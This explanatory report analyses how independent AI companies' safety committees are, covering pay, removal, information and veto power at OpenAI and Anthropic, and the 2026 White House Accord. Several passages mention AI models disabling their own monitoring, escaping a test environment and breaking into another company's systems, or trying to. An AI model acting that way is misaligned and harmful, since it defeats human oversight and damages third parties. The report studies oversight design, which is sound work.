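# Independence requirements for AI safety committees: members' pay, public office and the power to overrule company directors

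## What is an AI safety committee, and what would make it independent?

An AI safety committee is a standing group that oversees the safety of the AI models a company builds. Depending on its powers, its members may read test results before a release, ask for more safeguards or refuse the release altogether. Some committees are part of the company's board of directors, which is legally responsible for directing the company and can dismiss its chief executive. Others sit outside the board. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

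AI safety committees exist because of a conflict of interest. A company earns money by releasing models, and the people who can stop a release usually work for the company, owe it legal duties or own shares in it. Committee members with the same ties may see a danger and still allow the release. Independence here means the conditions that let members refuse a release even though refusal costs the company money and displeases the people who run it.

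### How a company is run

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. They elect directors, who appoint the chief executive and other senior executives to manage the daily work. Every American state has a law that puts the directors in charge, according to a legal casebook on Open Casebook.

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware's statute is the usual reference point. Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the directors manage the company's business or direct those who manage it, unless the certificate of incorporation (the founding document that the company files with the state) gives some of that power to someone else. *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide from the State of Delaware, lists setting long-term plans and hiring and firing executives among the directors' tasks.

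Directors owe fiduciary duties of loyalty and care. Loyalty requires them to put the company and its shareholders ahead of their own interests, and care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Judges rarely second-guess directors' decisions. Under the "business judgment rule", a decision stands if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and acted carefully and in good faith, even if the decision later looks unwise. Directors may not break the law for profit, but within the law they have wide discretion. They can turn down a lucrative release that worries them or approve one despite other people's concerns. In a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, directors must weigh that purpose alongside the shareholders' interests.

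Directors must also make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings problems to their attention. Lawyers call this the *Caremark* duty, after a Delaware case. According to Mondaq's *Does AI Care About Caremark?*, directors are liable under this duty only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, such as having no reporting system at all.

Boards delegate parts of their work to committees. In Delaware, a board committee has one or more directors and can use all the powers of the full board, as far as the directors' resolution or the bylaws (the company's internal rules) allow. It cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that the statute reserves for a shareholder vote. A written charter usually sets out the committee's tasks, membership and powers. A public company's audit committee, which oversees the accounts, must have a charter and be made up of independent directors.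 An independent director has no employment, business or family tie to the company that could sway their judgement, though the exact test varies from rule to rule and often allows directors to own the company's shares.

### Four kinds of safety body

Companies and journalists use similar names for bodies with very different powers. The table sorts these bodies by who sits on them and what they can decide.

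| Kind of body | Who sits on it | What it can decide | Who can undo the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management group | Employees | Recommendations, or stops within the authority that executives lend it | The chief executive or the directors |
| Committee of the board | Directors | Whatever the full board delegates, within company law | Usually the full board |
| Body outside the board | Trustees or outside experts | Whatever a contract or a special class of shares allows | Depends on the contract or the certificate |
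| Public authority | Officials | Whatever a statute allows, including orders to a company | Courts, the legislature, sometimes senior officials |

Management groups are the easiest to set up. One example is Microsoft's AETHER Committee, which advises the company's leadership on AI. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) notes that such groups have the advantage that employees know the organisation and can find things out. But senior managers can disband the group whenever they like, and its members have no legal means of enforcing their decisions.

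A board committee has more authority, because its members are directors and can exercise the board's powers. OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee as a board committee in 2024. The weakness of board committees is that the full board sets their powers and can ordinarily change them.

A body outside the board gets its power from a contract or from shares. Meta's Oversight Board works by contract. Meta funds a trust, which funds a company that hires the experts who make binding rulings on what stays up on Facebook and Instagram. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors through shares, and *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) notes that its appointees now make up a majority of the company's board. Under Delaware law, a company's certificate of incorporation can give the holders of one class of shares the right to elect certain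 directors, and then only those holders can remove those directors without cause. This power is indirect, because choosing directors does not itself decide whether a particular model is safe to release.

Public authorities can have the most power over AI companies, because a statute can bind a company without its consent. In November 2026 a panel of experts convened by California's governor recommended that state officials should be able to order an emergency shutdown of an AI system when its maker refuses to contain it, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The legislature would have to act on the recommendation. A public body that is independent of the companies can still be exposed to political pressure. The same month, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the federal government's AI testing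 centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had received requests to report informally to a White House office.

Analysts who grade AI companies already treat some of these bodies as separate safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives half of its mark for oversight to a board committee on risk and the other half to governing bodies outside the board. It gives one company's framework 90% for the committee and 0% for outside bodies, which makes 45% for oversight overall. These marks are based on what a company has written down, so they don't show whether the committee would ever refuse anything.

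### Five tests of independence

Whether a body is independent depends on five things: who appoints its members, who can remove them, who pays them and on what basis, who controls their information and staff, and whose decision is final. A company can get some of these right and others wrong.

Executives who choose their own overseers can pick people who are unlikely to challenge them. Schuett and colleagues think an ethics board is more independent if it appoints its own future members, because a company that appoints them can change the board's direction over time. However, a board that appoints its own members is accountable to nobody for its choices.

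How members can be removed matters as much as how they are appointed, because members who can lose their seats over a refusal have a reason to avoid refusing. Removal protection is a rule that allows dismissal only for stated causes, or only by someone other than the people the member oversees. The Delaware Code offers directors little of this protection by default. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director with or without cause, though they need a cause if the directors serve staggered terms, unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Short terms can have much the same effect as easy dismissal, so Yoshino and Lemos's complaint that Anthropic's trustees serve only one year at a time is serious.

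A member's independence can depend on who sets their pay and what that pay varies with. Directors of Delaware companies set their own pay unless the certificate of incorporation or bylaws restrict them. Pay independence means that a member's income and wealth do not rise or fall with the company's results or the member's own decisions. Shares and options plainly breach it. A flat fee can also breach it if the recipient hopes to be hired again. Rif Saurous, who works at the auditing nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they want the work to continue. In response, the Californian panel considered having state officials assign auditors to companies.

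Control over information is easy to overlook because charters seldom list it as a power. Schuett and colleagues note that managers can withhold facts, overemphasise some of them, send them late or bury them in long documents to steer overseers who rely on the company for information. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, so committee members can be badly informed without being legally at fault. Overseers depend less on what managers choose to send if they have their own staff and the right to question any employee.

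A committee's independence also depends on who makes the final decision. An override is a decision by the directors to go ahead with something the safety committee has refused. If directors can override freely, a refusal is only advice. With a delaying veto, the committee can hold up a release for a fixed time or until its conditions are met, after which others may decide. A one-way veto is stronger because nobody in the organisation can reverse it. It lets the committee stop an action but gives it no power to order anything.

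A committee that passes most of these tests may still achieve very little. Suppose a charitable foundation with no stake in a company called Larkfield AI picks the five members of Larkfield's safety committee. They serve six-year terms, and only a judge can remove them, and only for misconduct. Each receives $250,000 a year from a trust that Larkfield funded in advance, and none may hold Larkfield shares. Under the company's certificate of incorporation, the directors cannot release a model that the committee has refused. The committee therefore passes the tests of appointment, removal, pay and finality.

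The committee has no staff, though. Larkfield's product managers write its briefings, hire the outside firm that tests the models, and summarise that firm's findings for the committee. During testing, a new model switches off its own monitoring in 6 runs out of 2,000. The managers have a launch date to meet, and they record the episode on page 212 of the committee's file as a logging fault. The members receive the file two days before they vote, find no reason to refuse, and approve the release by five votes to none. No one has threatened or bribed them, and no one could have overruled their veto, but the managers determined the outcome when they wrote the file.

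The same committee might well have found page 212 if it had had two engineers of its own and direct access to the evaluator. But the five tests do not guarantee that members are competent or brave, and no charter can. Schuett and colleagues attribute most of an ethics board's value to its members and their willingness to pursue its mission.

### An early design guide

*How to design an AI ethics board* appeared in April 2023, before OpenAI's board had a safety committee and long before the White House accord. It mainly sets out design options, based largely on existing boards, and does not measure which of them reduce risk. It defines an ethics board as a collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, which covers most of what companies now call safety committees.

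"How to Design an AI Ethics Board" groups the design choices under five questions. What is the board responsible for, such as advising directors, reviewing releases, assessing risks or protecting whistleblowers? Is it part of the company or a separate legal entity? Who sits on it, for how long, and who can remove them? How does it decide, and do its decisions bind the company? What money, information and outside expertise does it have? The paper recommends that removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, and that no member should ever be removed over the substance of a decision.

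Schuett and colleagues discuss pay mostly as a matter of recruitment. Members could serve unpaid, receive expenses or draw a full salary. Axon, a maker of police equipment, paid members of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, while members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six figures. Schuett and colleagues argue that full-time members need proper pay to attract qualified people. They see the source of the money as a threat to independence, since a company can use funding as leverage, and they prefer indirect arrangements such as Meta's payment of several years' funding into a trust. They do not discuss shares or bonuses. They also dismiss state funding as implausible, so they do not consider public officers.

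They say an outside board can make binding decisions if the company agrees to them by contract, but it cannot physically or legally force the company to comply. At worst, the company breaks the contract and faces liability. For a board inside the company, they think binding decisions are very difficult and perhaps impossible to secure. They also say any such agreement must specify whether the company can override a decision, and under what conditions. For example, a contract could let the directors override a decision if they reach the same voting majority as the ethics board did. This would restrain a divided board of directors, but not one whose members all want to override the decision.

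Members without binding powers can still publish their objections or resign. Nine of the eleven members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. A company that cares about its reputation or needs to keep its engineers may take the threat of resignations seriously, but members who resign can no longer oversee the company.

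Yoshino and Lemos, both members of Meta's Oversight Board, went further in July 2026. They want AI companies to accept oversight bodies that make binding decisions, have irrevocable funding and control their own membership, with members serving fixed, staggered terms that end early only for cause. They cite their own board, which has issued more than 200 decisions that bound Meta and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta adopted about three quarters of the recommendations in whole or in part. This record is some evidence that a large company will accept outside rulings. However, a refusal to release a new model could cost an AI company a great deal, whereas a ruling on a single post costs Meta almost nothing.

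### The strongest proposal and its weaker versions

The strongest proposal would also make members of the safety committee public officers, which none of these writers asks for. Members would hold an office created by statute, owe their duties to the public, and usually be appointed and paid by the state. Their pay would be fixed. Directors could not override them, so a refusal would be a one-way veto. Such a committee would unusually combine the legal standing of a public authority with a role in a private company's decisions.

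Weaker versions give up one element after another. In descending order of strength, measured by how much the directors have to surrender, they are:

1. Private members with fixed pay and removal protection hold a one-way veto.
2. The same members hold a delaying veto, so that the directors can go ahead once the period has run out or the conditions are met.
3. The directors can override at any time, but only by a special majority and with published reasons.
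4. Independent directors form a committee of the board on ordinary directors' pay, and the full board can override them by a simple vote.
5. A group of employees or outside experts gives advice.

The ranking of the second and third versions is debatable. A six-month delay binds even unanimous directors, whereas a special-majority rule would let them override a refusal the same afternoon. A three-day delay would be weaker than either a six-month delay or a special-majority rule.

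Each element can also exist without the others. A company could fix its committee members' pay but keep its directors' right to override the committee, or it could grant a veto to members who still hold its shares. Only lawmakers can create a public office. Of the changes a company can make alone, fixed pay is probably the easiest, because its directors normally set directors' pay already.

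## How independent are AI companies' own safety bodies today?

OpenAI's safety committee can halt the release of a model. Anthropic has a trust that chooses most of the company's directors and influences releases only through them. Both have more authority than a group of employees who advise executives, but neither passes all five tests: appointment, removal, pay, staff and information, and the final word.

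### OpenAI's committee in 2024

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after it briefly dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four directors were members: Altman, Bret Taylor, who led the committee, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman (OpenAI, 2024). The other five founding members were senior technical employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Six of the nine, Altman and five employees who answered to him, therefore worked for the company they were overseeing.

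The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes, after which the directors would decide which of its recommendations to adopt.

One recommendation was to make the committee more independent. In September 2024 Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and Altman and the other employees left the committee. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, along with Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June.

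The committee also gained some power over releases. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it would oversee them "along with the full board" and could delay one until the company had dealt with its safety concerns. The wording left unclear whether it could delay a release that the rest of the board wanted. Members still got much of their information from the people they oversaw. Company leaders would brief them on safety tests before major releases, and they would have regular contact with OpenAI's safety and security teams.

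### The agreements of October 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. In 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In Delaware the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. In October 2025 both officials agreed not to oppose a revised plan. Under it, the Foundation controls OpenAI Group, a new public benefit corporation that runs the business.

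The safety committee stayed with the Foundation. Under OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee can require safety measures for a model, "up to and including halting the release", even if the model falls within the applicable risk limits. Without that provision, executives could answer any refusal by saying that the model had passed the company's own tests. The company must also sign a contract with the Foundation that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also lists the power to halt releases among Delaware's conditions.

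Under a second provision, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions, whereas directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation weigh its public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. If a two-month delay would cost OpenAI $3 billion in sales but give engineers time to fix a flaw that helps users design weapons, its directors may not consider the lost sales when deciding whether to delay.

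This rule is unusually strict, but directors who want to release a model can often find a reason that has nothing to do with shareholders. They could argue that a delay would help a less careful competitor, or that people are safer when more of them have access to powerful AI. OpenAI has made an argument like the second, presenting broad release as one of the better ways to make AI safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The argument may be right, and directors may sincerely believe it. But if their real motive were money, outsiders would struggle to prove it.

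The memorandum also gives the committee's chair good access to information. The chair, who must be a director of the Foundation but not of the company, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. The chair receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get on AI safety and security. The company must provide the Foundation with the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

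The memorandum has no rules on how much committee members earn, whether they may own shares in the company, how long they serve or why the Foundation may dismiss them. It names Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring but does not guarantee that he will stay.

### Two boards with almost the same directors

The main weakness in OpenAI's arrangement is the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, reported that these directors included the other three members of the safety committee. Three of the four people who could halt a release were therefore also directors of the company proposing it.

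OpenAI defends the overlap in *Our structure*, saying that it helps the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success advance together and avoids "fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, because a committee whose members know the company's plans can raise an objection months before a launch, when engineers can still act on it easily. The legal duties also conflict less on safety than on other subjects, since a person who sits on both boards must put the mission first in both roles. Directors with two seats must attend annual training on these duties, though the company's own chief compliance officer helps provide it.

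If the committee halts a model that the company's directors want to release, the directors cannot outvote the committee, because the contract requires its approval. They also cannot abolish the committee's power to halt releases without breaking the agreement with California, which neither side can end without the other's consent.

But the contract is between the Foundation and the company, and largely the same people direct both. They can amend it without outside consent, as long as they promptly send material changes to California's attorney general. Replacing the committee's members would be easier, since the memorandum does not protect them from removal. If directors did so for commercial reasons, they would breach their duty to the mission and an attorney general could take them to court, but the model might be on sale before a judge heard the case.

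Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, counted six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time who had such ties or had investments in OpenAI's market. D'Angelo, a member of the safety committee since 2024, runs Quora, whose Poe service is a large OpenAI customer. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. They lead Nubank and BNY, financial companies that buy OpenAI's services.

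The head of a bank that buys OpenAI's software does not get richer whenever OpenAI does. Owning shares in an OpenAI supplier is more worrying, because the supplier's sales rise as OpenAI expands. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, D'Angelo personally owns shares in Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the agreement with California. If so, a member of the safety committee has a financial interest in OpenAI's growth even if he owns no OpenAI shares. The agreement requires most of OpenAI's directors to be independent, but the board itself decides whether a director's outside interests are a problem.

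The Foundation has a large financial interest of its own. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) puts the Foundation's stake in the company at 26%, worth about $130 billion. At that valuation, a release that raised the company's value by 1% would add $1.3 billion to the Foundation's assets. The Foundation will receive extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warns that this could bias the committee towards speed.

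Committee members would not personally receive this money, and on safety questions they are barred from considering any shareholder's financial interests, which on its face includes the Foundation's. Still, they are directors of a charity that could fund far more medical research if OpenAI grew quickly. That prospect might influence even a member who would never approve a release for personal gain.

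Other shareholders also have some influence, because they can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Committee members who sit on both boards could lose their company seats this way but keep their Foundation seats. Not For Private Gain thinks investors could use this power to remove directors they consider too devoted to the mission. The limit on removals and the Foundation's large holding make a mass removal unlikely.

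### What the committee has done with its powers

For its first two years, outsiders could not tell whether the committee had ever used its powers. In a November 2025 interview with O'Brien, Kolter said the committee could ask the company to delay a release until particular safeguards were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever halted one, because its proceedings were confidential.

Kolter testified in May 2026 at the trial of a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought against the company. According to Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. In many other cases, members had delayed the model by asking for more information before their final review. Kolter said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

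This is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what managers present. The requests for information are especially encouraging, since poorly informed members can approve a dangerous model in good faith. But Not For Private Gain points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows when or why the committee used these powers. A three-month delay to a flagship model when a competitor was about to launch would be much stronger evidence of independence than a three-day wait for a missing test result.

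The lack of pushback has two plausible explanations. OpenAI's executives may accept the committee's authority even when a delay is expensive, or the committee may so far have asked only for inexpensive delays. An open dispute would help distinguish between these explanations, but Kolter's testimony doesn't describe one.

### The September 2026 critique

Not For Private Gain published a longer assessment of the committee in September 2026. Its signatories work for two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. They are not neutral judges, since they call the restructuring a major loss for the public, but they rate OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases, citing Kolter's testimony. They rate it "potentially noncompliant" on providing the Foundation with resources and on considering only the mission in safety decisions.

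The coalition's first complaint is about staff. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. The hires Observer describes were for grant programmes, finance and operations, and the Foundation was still looking for an executive director.

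At the Musk trial, a lawyer asked Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, whether the Foundation had staff for AI safety research. Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain says this is hard to reconcile with the Foundation's duty to oversee the company. However, the lawyer had asked about research, and a body can oversee safety work without doing research itself.

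The agreement with California makes the apparent lack of staff more puzzling. The Foundation's board makes the final decision on what support it reasonably needs, so the company could not easily refuse a request for, say, four engineers to work for the committee. If the committee has no staff of its own, that is more likely because the Foundation's directors have not insisted on any. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. He also signed the 2026 critique.

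The coalition also objects that nobody outside OpenAI knows how far the committee's authority extends. The committee has the right to approve company actions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI has not explained publicly what it thinks those words cover. A new model obviously qualifies, but it is less clear whether the committee must approve a military contract, a training run or the decision to restart a test after something has gone wrong. The details are in the contract between the company and the Foundation and in a September 2024 board resolution, neither of which OpenAI has published.

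This uncertainty became important in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI employees had noticed warning signs weeks earlier. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee was told about these signs or had any part in the decisions that led to the incident.

The committee's best-known power was of little use here because the models caused the damage during testing, before OpenAI had released them. The committee's remit covers model development as well as release, but its members meet part-time and rely on company briefings, so they can only act on problems that somebody reports to them. They could read a thorough safety report before each launch and still not know about an experiment that had begun to go wrong.

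OpenAI has acknowledged that the attack was serious, calling it a "warning shot". It said it was tightening controls on its agents, isolating its test environments more thoroughly and spending significantly more on ways to intervene quickly. In August it kept some work on its next model paused until that work met stricter security requirements. It has also said the safety committee will oversee its investigation. Kolter's testimony that nobody resisted the committee's requests also counts in the company's favour. None of this answers the coalition's question about what the committee knew before July.

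OpenAI's agreement with California gave it a year from the restructuring to have a second Foundation director who did not sit on the company's board. The Not For Private Gain coalition also complained that OpenAI had not yet named one, but this criticism was soon out of date.

### What has changed since then

On September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. Christiano is a prominent AI safety researcher who has worked at the federal government's AI testing centre. Like Kolter, he attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

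His appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's condition, which required that two Foundation directors, including Kolter, not sit on the company's board. California's condition calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides Kolter. "Current" could mean a director already in office in 2025, and OpenAI had written that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only there. *OpenAI Report Card* treats the requirement as met but calls the appointment the bare minimum. Because OpenAI added a new person, nobody had to give up a seat on the company's board, and nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

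The change may matter more on the committee than on the full board. If the other four members are the same as in November 2025, two of the five now have no seat on the company's board and would need only one more vote to stop a release.

Christiano also does not look like a friendly appointment. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He does not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he says joining is not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices. People who want a quiet committee do not usually choose someone who publishes such views on the day he joins. But nothing in the California agreement would stop the same board from replacing him.

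OpenAI must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The agreement does not set a date, but the Not For Private Gain coalition expected the first report about a year after the restructuring in late October 2025. The coalition wants the report to describe when the committee has required safeguards or delayed a model, and how the committee learns about incidents. It also wants specific figures on the committee's staff and money that outsiders can compare from year to year, because companies can easily fill such a report with general statements about their values. Finally, it wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive if the company goes public, which its finance chief has said could happen by 2027.

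California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that it had tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight". According to the Los Angeles Times, his office accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. No court has ruled on these allegations. Bonta's office had negotiated the committee's powers a year earlier, but he now blames the July incident on a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. He evidently does not think the committee's existence was enough to protect the public.

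### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic separates its overseers from its directors more clearly than OpenAI does. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one special share, which lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a summary of the company's amended prospectus. Anthropic intends the trust to have five independent trustees with experience in areas such as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

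When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said the trustees would have no financial stake in the company and would elect their own successors. This design is stronger than OpenAI's on pay and appointment, but the one-year terms that Yoshino and Lemos criticise undo part of the benefit. They may discourage a lone dissenter, because a trustee who wants to stay must win fellow trustees' support every year.

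The trust's power over safety is also slow, which makes it better suited to changing a company's general direction than to stopping a particular launch. Suppose the trustees learn on a Monday that Anthropic plans to release a model they consider dangerous on Friday. They can urge the directors to intervene. If the directors refuse, the trustees can use their share's voting rights to replace the directors they elected with new ones, who might still not stop the release. By the time the new directors have read the safety tests, the model may have been on sale for weeks. The threat of replacement may still influence directors long before a crisis.

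Anthropic's directors also work under a looser rule than OpenAI's. Anthropic says its arrangement balances shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public purpose. OpenAI Group's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests on safety questions. An Anthropic director who approved a risky release partly because refusing would cost billions could defend that choice as a fair balance, while an OpenAI director who did so for the same reason would break the rule.

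The trust shares control of Anthropic with the company's founders. On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an application to sell shares to the public. According to Financial Express, a separate company owned by the seven founders will hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder who stays involved will have one vote on how to use that share. Holders of ordinary shares, including the public, will have the remaining 49.9%. The founders include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board.

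Anthropic's original design let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. On that reading, the founders' 50.1% would not be enough alone, and the trust would remain independent only as long as the founders and employees tolerated it.

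Both groups have strong financial reasons to side with the company. The prospectus lists more than 240 million ordinary shares for each founder, and employees who own shares would lose money if a long delay damaged the business. But many employees may have joined Anthropic because of its stated concern about safety, and founder control could protect the company from outside investors who care only about returns. This defence relies on the character of a few people, and the trust was supposed to reduce that reliance.

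thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left, but thinks it still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

A mission statement about benefiting humanity does not give anyone the right to stop a release. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) observes that leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity, and quotes Google DeepMind's mission "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity".

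In 2025, two senior managers at Google DeepMind chaired its Responsibility and Safety Council, according to the company. Microsoft's AETHER Committee is also a management group. Members of such groups depend on the company for their salaries and promotions.

Meta's Oversight Board is far more independent, but it rules on posts and accounts, so it has no say in whether Meta releases an AI model. Google, Meta and xAI have promised independent board committees under the White House accord. How independent those committees are will depend on their charters.

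### The five tests compared

The table shows how OpenAI's committee, Anthropic's trust and internal groups such as AETHER do on the five tests. The entries on the trust's appointments and pay describe its 2023 design.

| Body | Appointment | Removal | Pay | Staff and information | Final word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board, most of whose members also direct the company | No protection in the agreement with California | No rule on pay or shares in that agreement; some members have outside business ties | The chair sees what the company's directors see; no publicly known staff of its own | Can halt a release, but the Foundation's board can replace its members |
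| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees elect their successors | Terms last only one year | Trustees have no financial stake in the company | Mostly indirect, through the directors it elects | The directors decide on releases; founders and employees together can overrule the trust, as thezvi reads the filing |
| Internal groups such as Microsoft's AETHER | Executives | Executives can disband the group | Members are company employees | Close to the work, but managers can withhold facts | Executives or directors |

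## What do laws and public commitments require?

The agreements that gave OpenAI's committee its power over releases bind only OpenAI. Rules that cover several AI companies are much vaguer. The White House Accord and the European Union's Code of Practice both provide for a board-level body to oversee safety, while California and New York laws mainly require companies to publish their own safety plans. None of these four restricts committee members' pay, protects members from removal or gives them the final decision on a release.

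### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and executives from AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

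The Accord describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
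4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole process, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

The reporting line in the fourth layer is valuable because a committee is harder to mislead when it hears directly from the outside testers. Larkfield's committee did not hear from them directly.

The Accord is much weaker on independence. The four clauses, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), call the committee "independent" without defining the word. They contain no rule on members' pay, shares, terms or dismissal. Google's parent company, Meta and Nvidia are listed on a stock exchange, so they already have a definition of an independent director they could use. That definition allows directors to own the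 company's shares, so a director with $50 million in shares could sit on the committee.

Companies can also meet the Accord's terms without creating a new committee, because they only have to "designate" one. A board could quickly give the job to its audit committee. One advantage is that audit committee members already face some limits on what the company may pay them. But people chosen for their knowledge of accounting may not recognise a dangerous test result.

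The Accord's commitments apply to companies that train and deploy models, which in OpenAI's case means OpenAI Group. OpenAI's existing safety committee fits these commitments awkwardly because it belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI could reasonably argue that a committee with power over the company's releases is better than one the company's own board can dissolve. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is not a board committee, though the directors it elects would be natural candidates for one.

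### Can the Accord's committee stop a release?

The committee's strongest power comes from its duty to "ensure any issues identified are remediated". A determined chair could read this as permission to withhold a model until engineers have fixed the issues, but the clause sets no deadline and does not mention releases.

Suppose an auditor finds, three days before a company plans to release a model, that the company's monitoring misses one in five of the model's attempts to break into outside systems. The committee insists on a repair. The chief executive promises one within six weeks and releases the model on schedule. If the repair arrives on time, the company has remedied the problem and can claim to have kept its commitment, even though customers used the model with faulty monitoring for more than five weeks.

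The auditor also has a narrow task, which is to assess whether controls are "operating as intended". A control can operate as intended and still be too weak. If a company decides that a person should review one in every 1,000 actions its AI agents take, an auditor can confirm that this happens. A good auditor might also ask whether the company should review one in ten, but the Accord does not require this.

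### How binding is it?

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. It sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of checking compliance, according to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*.

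Even as a promise, the Accord is weakly worded. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. They use "will" only when they commit to regular meetings about standards and best practices. By law, the agreements CFIUS negotiates with companies must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The former official thinks the Accord contains promising ideas but leaves others to create those conditions, and that it does nothing to change the companies' commercial incentives.

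This criticism is a little too harsh on the wording, because near the end of the Accord the companies also declare themselves "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. The National Law Review sees some value in six large companies endorsing the principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Accord a starting point for standards across the industry.

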